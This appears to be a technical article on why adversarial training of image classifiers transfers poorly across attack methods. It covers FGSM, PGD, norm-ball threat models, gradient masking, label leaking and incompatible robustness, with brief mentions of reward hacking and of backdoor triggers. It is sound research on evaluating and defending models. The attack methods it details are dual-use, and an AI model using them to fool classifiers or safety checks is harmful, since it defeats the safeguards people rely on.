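# Why adversarial training against one attack method transfers poorly to other attack methods

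## Adversarial training, search procedures and the changes an attacker may make

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that the network gives a wrong or forbidden output. While the network learns, an automatic procedure keeps attacking it and adds the altered inputs to the training data. The trained network usually resists that attack far better than before, but its resistance often weakens against a different attack, and sometimes disappears. The reason depends largely on how the two attacks differ. They may differ in the changes they can make to an input, or only in how they search for a harmful change.

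Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take in a picture as a list of numbers and output a label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting the photograph's numbers by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They also altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, with a larger shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another network misread 89.4% of them. Adversarial training reduced the error rate of the same kind of network on such digits to 17.9%.

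### The min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make a loss L small on average. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label y of an input x a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

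Here δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. The outer minimization finds the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

In practice, adversarial training works through small batches of inputs. For each batch, it attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and generated new adversarial examples at every step. Examples from earlier steps would exploit weaknesses of weights that the network no longer has.

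Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training uses a search that returns some allowed change, ideally one nearly as harmful as the worst. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a network's obscurity to a search as the true average of the worst-case loss minus the average loss that the search achieves. This difference cannot be negative, because the search returns one allowed change and the maximum is taken over all of them. So when training lowers the measured loss, the true loss may have fallen too, or the difference may have grown.

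### The two parts of an attack method

An attack method combines a threat model, which is the set S of changes the attacker may make, with a search procedure, which is the algorithm that looks for a harmful change inside S. Threat models in computer security are broader, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes the attacker's goals and knowledge as well as capabilities. Studies of image classifiers mostly hold goals and knowledge fixed by counting any wrong label as success and assuming that the attacker knows the network completely. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes this complete-knowledge, or "white-box", setting as the most common one for evaluation because it permits the strongest attacks. The set of changes can still vary, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko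 and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, defines its threat models by that set alone.

The usual sets limit the size of δ but measure it differently. An ℓ∞ limit applies to the largest change to any single value. An ℓ2 limit applies to the straight-line length of δ (the square root of the sum of squared changes). An ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes. Mathematicians call the set of all changes within such a limit a norm ball, although the ℓ∞ ball is shaped like a cube. The limit is the budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, RobustBench sets ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) and at 0.5 for ℓ2.

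As for searches, the simplest in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as a straight slope around x. If g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss rises with each input value, then a small change δ raises the loss by about δ·g. Under an ℓ∞ limit the best choice is to move every value by the full budget in the direction of its own slope:

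$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers. For a deep network, its accuracy depends on how nearly constant the slope stays between x and the edge of the allowed set.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on that assumption. It takes many small steps, measures the slope afresh at each one, and returns to the allowed set whenever a step has left it:

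$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in it. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the set and, for CIFAR-10 training, took seven steps of 2/255, with each value allowed to change by at most 8/255 in total. The formula above is the ℓ∞ version. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe how the step changes with the norm in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. For ℓ2, the step follows the gradient, rescaled to unit length. For ℓ1, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest slope. An ℓ∞ search therefore tends to make small changes across the whole image, while an ℓ1 search tends to make large changes to a few values.

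Some search procedures don't use gradients. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tries square-shaped changes at random positions and uses only the network's output scores. It keeps the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 threat model but uses a different search procedure.

Other attacks replace the threat model. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, which cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) recoloured images by applying a single function to every colour, so that all pixels of one shade of red, for example, change to the same new shade. They still used PGD to find the function, so only the set of allowed changes was new.

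The spatial attack also shows how much the choice of search method can matter under a fixed threat model. Engstrom and colleagues searched for adversarial rotations and shifts in two ways: by following gradients, and by trying all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The grid search did much better because the loss has many local maxima across rotations and shifts, and gradient steps get stuck on them.

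### Two kinds of transfer

Robustness transfers when the resistance a network gains by training on one attack method also holds against another. An attack method has two parts, so there are two basic cases.

Suppose only the search changes. If the training search found the inner maximum, and training made the loss there small, then no other search over the same allowed changes can find a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network. The guarantee holds only for inputs where the maximum is small. A network may do worse on new images than on its training images, but it would then do worse against the training search too. So if a network resists the training search on a set of test images, and a second search breaks it on the same images with the same budget, the first search must have missed harmful changes.

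Kurakin and colleagues found a severe case of poor transfer. Their ImageNet network, trained on one-step examples, classified 73.9% of images correctly under a one-step attack with a budget of 16/255, but only 1.5% under an iterated version of that attack with the same budget. A network with no adversarial training scored 0.7% against the iterated attack, so almost none of the gain carried over.

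Training with PGD comes much closer to what the argument predicts. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient searches would not find much higher losses. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against the seven-step search used in training, 45.8% against a twenty-step search, and 46.8% against one with a different loss function.

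The min-max problem contains no term for changes outside S, so even a perfect solution does not guarantee resistance under a different threat model. Carlini and colleagues draw a practical rule from this. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack that succeeds outside that limit is useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim. Resistance is guaranteed to transfer only when the new set of allowed changes lies inside the old one, because resistance to every change in a set includes resistance to every change in its subsets.

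### Why the norm balls do not contain one another

None of the standard sets of allowed changes contains another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 uses the full ℓ∞ budget, but the straight-line (ℓ2) length of that change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 can fall entirely on one value, moving it about 16 times as far as the ℓ∞ budget permits. The commonly used ℓ1 set, with a budget of 12, also neither contains nor fits inside either of the other two.

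| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Largest change to one value (ℓ∞ budget 0.031) | Straight-line length (ℓ2 budget 0.5) | Sum of changes (ℓ1 budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| All 3,072 values by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve values by 1, their full range | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Even resistance to two sets of changes combined may give only limited protection against a third. Croce and Hein (2021) calculated in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that a network which resisted every change in both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ set would be guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to a size of about 0.22, less than half the usual budget. Rotations are even further outside these sets. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a small rotation that a person would barely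 notice can be a very large change in any of these norms, because it moves edges and textures onto different pixels.

Some robustness can transfer even without a guarantee. Croce and Hein tested a network that had trained only on ℓ∞ changes and that classified 83.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. It scored 48.1% under ℓ∞ attack and 59.8% under ℓ2 attack, although the ℓ2 set includes changes far outside those in its training. Under ℓ1 attack it scored 7.7%. The geometry permits all three results but does not by itself explain why the network did so well under ℓ2 attack and so badly under ℓ1 attack.

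### Robust accuracy and union accuracy

Percentages like these are robust accuracies. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change in S, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this is intractable in general. The published figure is therefore the share that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack method. This is an upper bound on the ideal figure, and a weak search makes it too high. To tighten this bound, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four searches (two variants of PGD, a search for the smallest harmful change, and Square Attack), each of which works on the inputs that survived the earlier ones. The figure also means little without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that attack success rates likewise cannot be compared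 directly across threat models.

Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a stated list. It can never exceed the lowest of the separate robust accuracies, and it may fall well below that if different attacks succeed on different inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports a network trained on all three norms that scored 48.0% against ℓ∞ changes, 64.3% against ℓ2 and 53.0% against ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. Its union accuracy was 47.0%, so nearly every image that withstood the ℓ∞ attacks also withstood the others. This could not have been inferred from the separate scores, because they are also compatible with a union accuracy of zero. Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained network had a union accuracy of 7.7%, the same as its ℓ1 score, although its average over the three norms was 38.5%.

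### Adversarial examples that carry over between networks

Robustness transfer, in which a network trained against one attack method also resists another, is easy to confuse with an older use of "transfer" in this field. In the older use, an adversarial example transfers when it is made for one network and also fools another. This often happens, even when the two networks have different designs or training data.

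An attacker can compute changes on a stand-in network and try them on the real target. This is another search procedure within the same threat model, and it does not depend on the target's own gradients. It was weak against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which scored 87.3% on unaltered images. FGSM changes computed on the network itself reduced accuracy to 56.1%, while those computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 67.0%, and those from a copy without adversarial training to 85.6%. Carlini and colleagues still recommend the test because it can expose a network whose gradients mislead a direct search.

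### Four views of why robustness transfers poorly

The first view is that the network learns to defeat the search used in training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that when a one-step search approximates the inner maximum, training can reach a low loss either because no harmful change exists or because harmful changes exist but the search no longer finds them, which is called gradient masking. The second view is that poor transfer comes from the data. Different kinds of change spoil different features of an image, so the features that help a network resist one kind may be destroyed by another. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a conflict exists in a simple artificial task.

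The third view is that training covers too few of the possible attacks, so a new attack produces inputs unlike any the network has learned from. The fourth view is that part of the failure comes from how transfer is measured. Researchers choose the budgets and decide which attacks to pair, and if the test attack has a disproportionately large budget, transfer will look poor whatever the network has learned.

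## First view: the network learns to defeat the search used in training

A network's weights enter adversarial training twice. They determine the loss at every altered input, and a gradient search also computes its direction from them, so they help determine which altered input the search returns. If δ̂(θ) is the change that the search finds for weights θ, then training in practice minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\; x+\hat{\delta}(\theta),\; y)\big]$$

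and not the true worst-case loss. This quantity can therefore fall simply because δ̂(θ) has moved away from the harmful changes. On the first view, such gradient masking is what usually happens when a network resists its training search and then fails against another search with the same budget.

Masking is an unintended effect of the training algorithm. Mądry and colleagues justify training on the altered inputs with Danskin's theorem, from optimization. If the altered input is the true inner maximum and the loss is smooth, a small weight change that lowers the loss at that input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not guarantee this when the search returns a point well short of the maximum. Training then lowers the loss at that point, but the worst-case loss can stay the same or grow.

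### A loss curve that defeats a single step

Suppose that an input consists of one number, that the attacker may change it by any δ between −1 and 1, and that the loss is

$$L(\delta) = 1 + \delta - 2\delta^3$$

The loss on the unaltered input is 1. The slope is 1 − 6δ², which equals 1 at δ = 0, so FGSM increases δ by the full budget, to δ = 1. The loss there is 0, lower than before the attack. The worst change is δ = −1, where the loss is 2.

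A search that takes small steps from 0 does better but still misses the true maximum. It climbs until the slope vanishes at δ = 1/√6 (about 0.41), where the loss is about 1.27. The slope is negative to the left of −0.41, so a search that starts there climbs to the true maximum at −1. A uniformly random start falls in that region about 30% of the time, so ten random starts would find the true maximum with a probability of about 97%.

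| Search | Final δ | Loss reached | Shortfall from the true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full step from 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Small steps from 0 | 0.41 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Small steps from a random start below −0.41 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The last column gives, for a single input, what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. A network with this loss curve would appear perfectly robust when tested with FGSM, and one-step training would have nothing left to correct.

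The budget matters too. If the attacker may change the input by at most 0.4, the slope stays positive over the whole interval, so the single step finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues observed something similar in real networks. With small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM landed near the points PGD found, so FGSM was a reasonable search to train on. With large budgets, training on FGSM gave no robustness to PGD.

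### One-step training on ImageNet

The best-known early case is the ImageNet network that scored 73.9% under a one-step attack and 1.5% under an iterated one. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one full step to make the class with the lowest predicted probability more likely. The iterated version takes 20 smaller steps, moving each pixel value by one brightness level at a time within a budget of 16 levels.

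Adversarial training with the one-step attack raised the network's accuracy under that attack from 29.5% to within four points of its accuracy on clean images. Training on any of the one-step attacks the researchers tried also improved accuracy under all the others. The gain did not carry over to iterated attacks. Under one that raises the loss on the correct label, the adversarially trained network scored 23.2%, slightly worse than the 25.9% of an ordinary network.

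Kurakin and colleagues suspected that their networks were too small. They had also tried training on iterated examples, but it didn't help. They were somewhat reassured that iterated examples seldom fooled a second network, which seemed to offer indirect protection against attackers who cannot see the weights. Gradient masking became the leading explanation only later, though there was already a sign of it in their results.

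### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on plain FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of attacked ones. The attack had failed, since it made the network more accurate. They called this effect label leaking and attributed it to FGSM's use of the correct label to compute its change. A single step changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognize the change and recover the label from it. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use that label.

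Two checks supported this explanation. With the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label, accuracy was lower on attacked images than on clean ones (72.0% against 77.3%). The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. An older MNIST network also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000, few enough to be masked by its ordinary errors on adversarial images.

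Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, reported a result that this account does not easily explain. They trained a CIFAR-10 network only on the least-likely-class attack, so the training examples could not have carried the true label in this way. The network's accuracy was still higher under FGSM with a budget of 16 levels (95.2%) than on clean images (92.3%), but it was only 9.2% under an iterated attack with a budget of 4 levels.

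Na and colleagues give a geometric explanation, based on comparing the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version as the budget increased. At budgets between roughly one and three levels, the correlation turned slightly negative, which means that moving further in the same direction lowers the loss again. The cubic curve has this shape to the right of 0.41. They also found that the gradient changed faster along its own direction than along a random one, so the loss surface bends more sharply along the path that a one-step search takes.

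The idea of a readable pattern reappears in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares one-step changes to backdoor triggers. These triggers are patterns that an attacker plants in training data so that a network will give a chosen label to inputs containing them. The researchers examined CIFAR-10 networks that had lost all or most of their resistance to PGD during one-step training. These networks classified attacked training images at least as accurately as clean ones. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that pushed each change away from the average change for its class. With one common form of one-step training, the network finished with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 0% without the term.

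That is decent evidence that a pattern shared within each class plays some part. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the changes for different classes, which were distinct earlier in training, overlapped almost completely once the networks had lost their robustness. Any class pattern must therefore be a weak component of the whole change, as the researchers propose. The geometric account does not need such a pattern, though both explanations could be true of the same network.

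### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues stated the two outcomes of one-step training formally, for a sufficiently flexible network whose training loss is near zero. In a robust solution, no allowed change produces a high loss:

$$L(\theta, x^{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In a masked solution, which they called a degenerate minimum, the single step lands far below the maximum:

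$$L(\theta, x^{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The training loss contains only the left-hand side of these expressions, so it does not distinguish between the two. Tramèr and colleagues compared the masked solution to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

They compared Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network with an ordinary network of the same design, Inception v3, to find out which solution training had reached. All the attacks used a budget of 16 levels.

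| Measurement | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one step, as a share of the loss from an iterated search | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under one-step changes from the network's own gradients | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under one-step changes borrowed from an undefended Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
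| Error under a random step followed by a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. The cosine between the single step and the direction that a more careful search took was low even for the ordinary network, and it was close to 0 after adversarial training.

The one-step search failed because the gradient pointed in the wrong direction, not because it was too small to be informative. A flat loss around the image would have made the gradient small, but the adversarially trained network had the longer gradients, so its loss was steep there.

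The error rates support the same conclusion without any assumption about the shape of the loss. An attacker who knows a network completely should do at least as well as one who has to work from another network. This was true of the ordinary network, which had 69.6% error on changes made with its own gradients and 43.8% on changes borrowed from another network. The order was reversed for the adversarially trained network. Its own gradients raised the error only from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%, while changes from a network without adversarial training raised it to 36.3%. More harmful changes therefore existed within the budget, but the network's own gradients led the attack away from them.

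Adversarial training made the search produce changes that were weaker against other networks too. One-step changes computed on the ordinary network caused 39.2% error in an undefended Inception v4, while those computed on the adversarially trained network caused 31.1%. Na and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network kept 16.2% accuracy under changes from another ordinary network and 31.6% under changes from an adversarially trained one. If the trained network had only learned to resist the particular changes that FGSM-like attacks make, those changes should have remained as harmful to other networks.

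Some networks are more prone to this than others, because masking requires a network flexible enough for its loss to curve sharply near the data. When Tramèr and colleagues trained several small networks on MNIST with FGSM, the single step's loss fell to 0% of the iterated search's loss on two convolutional designs (the kind usual for images), down from 17% and 25%. It still reached 16% on a plain fully connected network, whose loss stayed closer to a straight line.

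### Masking in other defences

The term "gradient masking" is older than this work. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) applied it to a whole category of defences and got past them with changes computed on a substitute network. One target, protected by defensive distillation, withstood direct attack but not the changes from the substitute. Another, which had undergone adversarial training with a small budget of 0.15, misclassified up to 71.25% of the examples made on the substitute. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, the changes in those examples were larger than those used in the network's training, which weakens the figure as evidence of masking.

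The problem was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Many defences obstruct the gradient with an added component. Uesato and colleagues, for example, studied a defence that compresses each image before classifying it, and no useful gradient passes through the compression step. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 15% against image changes computed on the undefended network, and 0% against a gradient-free attack on the whole system.

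Adversarial training adds no such component, so any masking has to develop in the weights during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) observed this. Early in training, FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did. Later, the loss surface curved sharply near the images and FGSM stopped working. A network trained with PGD showed no such curvature at either stage. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) also plotted a convoluted loss surface for an FGSM-trained network and a smooth one for a PGD-trained network.

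*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that when adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss surface, the network becomes more robust and simple attacks become about as effective as complex ones. A wide gap in effectiveness between a simple and a complex attack on the same network, with the same budget, is therefore a reason to suspect gradient masking.

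### Why a random step exposes the masking

FGSM computes the gradient only at the original image. One-step training therefore depends only on the slope of the loss surface at that image, which sets the direction of the step, and the loss where the step ends. If the slope is misleading only in a small region around the image, a search can avoid the problem by moving outside that region before computing a gradient.

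Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It moves every input value up or down at random by α, then spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step from the new point:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here z is random noise, and no value moves by more than ε in total. On the cubic curve, with α set to half the budget, the random step leads to δ = 0.5 or δ = −0.5. The slope is −0.5 at both points, so the gradient step moves δ left by 0.5. This takes δ from −0.5 to the maximum at −1, where the loss is 2, or from 0.5 back to 0, where the loss is 1. Both losses are higher than the loss of 0 that FGSM finds, and both attacks compute only one gradient.

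The random step raised the adversarially trained ImageNet network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Part of this increase is unrelated to masking, since the same change raised the ordinary network's error from 69.6% to 80.0%, but that is a rise of only 10 points, compared with 38. An attack with two gradient steps caused 58.3% error in the adversarially trained network, less than the attack that replaced the first gradient step with a random one, so the network's gradient was a worse guide than a random direction for the first step.

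This last result did not hold on a second adversarially trained network, an Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps caused 41.6% error and the random-step attack caused 37.5%. The random-step attack still caused much more error than the plain single step, which caused 21.4%, so the gradients were misleading but not worse than random.

On MNIST, the effect depended on whether the network randomly dropped part of each input during training. The error of one FGSM-trained network that did not do this rose from 4.3% to 40.6% when the attack began with a random step. The error of a version that did barely changed (11.6% without the random step and 11.1% with it). Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of changes that random dropping produces, which makes it harder for the weights to adapt to any one of them.

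Training on the random-step attack did not solve the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the network reached more than 90% accuracy under the random-step attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. The weights had adapted to the new search much as they had to the old one. The researchers therefore turned to ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the changes are computed on other networks that the weights in training cannot influence.

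These tests can reveal masking, but a network that passes them may still be masked. After *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* drew attention to the problem, many researchers began checking their defences against a list of five typical symptoms. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list misses some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise into the network, so it is not conclusive.

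### Whether the training loss rewards masking

The degenerate-minimum argument requires only that a masked solution have about the same training loss as a robust one. The masked solution's loss need not be lower, although saying that the network "learns to defeat" the search suggests that it is.

Recent measurements favour the weaker claim, at least in one setting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks every 100 batches as they went through catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during training. Between two consecutive saves, the cosine between the FGSM and ten-step PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, and accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

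Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Pan measured the training loss along a straight line from this average to the current weights, recomputing the attack at each point, and the loss never varied by more than 7.5%. After the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy along this line, and the loss at the masked end was no lower than at the robust end. Pan interprets this as the weights drifting into masking because the training loss barely changes along the way and so doesn't push them back.

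Label leaking, however, suggests that training does reward masking. A robust network should not classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, yet Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM-trained network did so by about ten percentage points. It was therefore probably scoring better on the measure used in training than any robust network could have. Masking fails in the same way under a better search whether it arises through drift or reward, but Pan's experiments, which cover one small network design on one dataset, don't establish how often each occurs.

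### Where the explanation stops

Masking can explain a failure only when the second search is limited to the same set of allowed changes as the training search. A network trained on ℓ∞ changes can misclassify a rotated image even if its training search worked perfectly, because the rotated image is usually outside the set that was searched.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. The network had kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest ℓ∞ attack in its original tests. Rotating each digit by 20 degrees caused less than 5% error, but rotating the digits and then applying an iterated ℓ∞ attack reduced accuracy to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%.

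An ordinary network can show the same behaviour without any adversarial training if every pixel value is first rounded to 0 or 1. More than 80% of the values in an average MNIST image are already exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding cancels nearly all changes of up to 0.3, whatever search produced them. With rounding, the network made at most 11.4% errors under the iterated ℓ∞ attack, but it did as badly as the PGD-trained network on the rotated and flipped digits. Its resistance to small changes was genuine, but rounding cannot turn a digit upright or restore a flipped pixel.

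## Second view: different kinds of change call for different features

The network that rounds its pixels resists small changes but not flipped pixels. According to the second view, adversarial training generally has the same limitation. A classifier bases its answer on features, which are measurable patterns in the input that tend to go with a label. Training against one kind of change teaches the network to rely on features that survive it, but another kind of change may destroy those features.

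### Features are robust only against particular changes

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined the terms for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

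It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Because the definition of a robust feature depends on Δ, the same feature can be robust for one set of changes and useless for another.

The robust-features hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues holds that ordinary networks are fragile because real data contain many features that are useful but not robust, and ordinary training picks up anything that improves accuracy. To test it, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, almost every label in the new training set looks wrong. Yet a second network trained on this set classified 63.3% of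 unaltered test images correctly, against 95.3% after normal training. Even when the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content always suggested a wrong class, accuracy was 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The tiny changes must therefore have carried information about the classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical data.

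They also worked out a case in which the choice of norm shapes what the classifier learns. Each of the two classes is a Gaussian cloud of points. Ordinary training learns the true shape of the clouds, so the classifier treats a short step along a narrow direction as strong evidence of which class a point belongs to. Training against ℓ2 changes blends the true shape with a round one, so the classifier relies less on directions in which a small ℓ2 change could alter its answer. A different norm would presumably favour different directions, but the proof covers only ℓ2.

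### A task in which ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh went further and proved that two kinds of robustness can be incompatible. In their artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 values:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

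The value x₀ is a strong feature because it is large and usually has the same sign as the label. Each of the other values is a weak feature because its average has the label's sign but a size of only η, which is tiny compared with its random noise of size 1. Together the weak features are informative because their sum is on average α standard deviations from zero, on the side of the correct label.

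An attacker can cancel the strong feature by changing one value by a large amount, which an ℓ1 limit can allow but a small ℓ∞ limit does not. To cancel the weak features, the attacker must shift all d values slightly. These shifts fit within a small ℓ∞ limit, but they add up to a very large change under ℓ1.

Tramèr and Boneh call two sets of changes mutually exclusive if no classifier does better against them, on average, than a trivial one. With two classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time under any attack, so the threshold is an average error of 1/2. Their Theorem 1 establishes this for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and ℓ1 changes of up to 2. For every classifier f,

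$$\tfrac12\big(\text{error under } \ell_\infty \text{ changes} + \text{error under } \ell_1 \text{ changes}\big) \ge \tfrac12$$

The proof compares two altered inputs. The first has label +1, with 2η subtracted from every weak feature. Its weak features look like those of class −1, while its strong feature x₀ still looks like that of class +1. The second has label −1, with x₀ replaced by −x₀, which uses an ℓ1 budget of exactly 2. Its strong feature also looks like that of class +1, and its weak features look like those of class −1. The two altered inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument works with the labels exchanged. A classifier's accuracies under these two changes therefore sum to exactly 1, and more damaging changes within the same budgets can only reduce the total.

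Suppose d = 10,000, α = 2 and x₀ is correct 95% of the time. Then η = 0.02, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.04. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100.

| Classification rule | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under ℓ∞ changes of 0.04 | Error under ℓ1 changes of 2 | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 52.5% |
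| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| Most accurate rule for unaltered inputs | 0.8% | 90.7% | 12.7% | 51.7% |

The ℓ∞ attack can move x₀ only from 1 to 0.96, so the first rule stays as accurate as before, but the ℓ1 attack reverses x₀ completely. The ℓ∞ attack shifts the sum of the weak features by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, taking its mean from 200 to −200, while the ℓ1 attack shifts it by just 2. The third rule, sign(2.94x₀ + 0.04Σxᵢ), combines both sources of evidence and is the most accurate when there is no attack, but its average accuracy under the two attacks is no better than that of the other two rules.

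Under the definition of robust usefulness, the average of y·x₀ falls from 0.9 on unaltered inputs to 0.86 when Δ is the ℓ∞ set and to −1.1 when Δ is the ℓ1 set.

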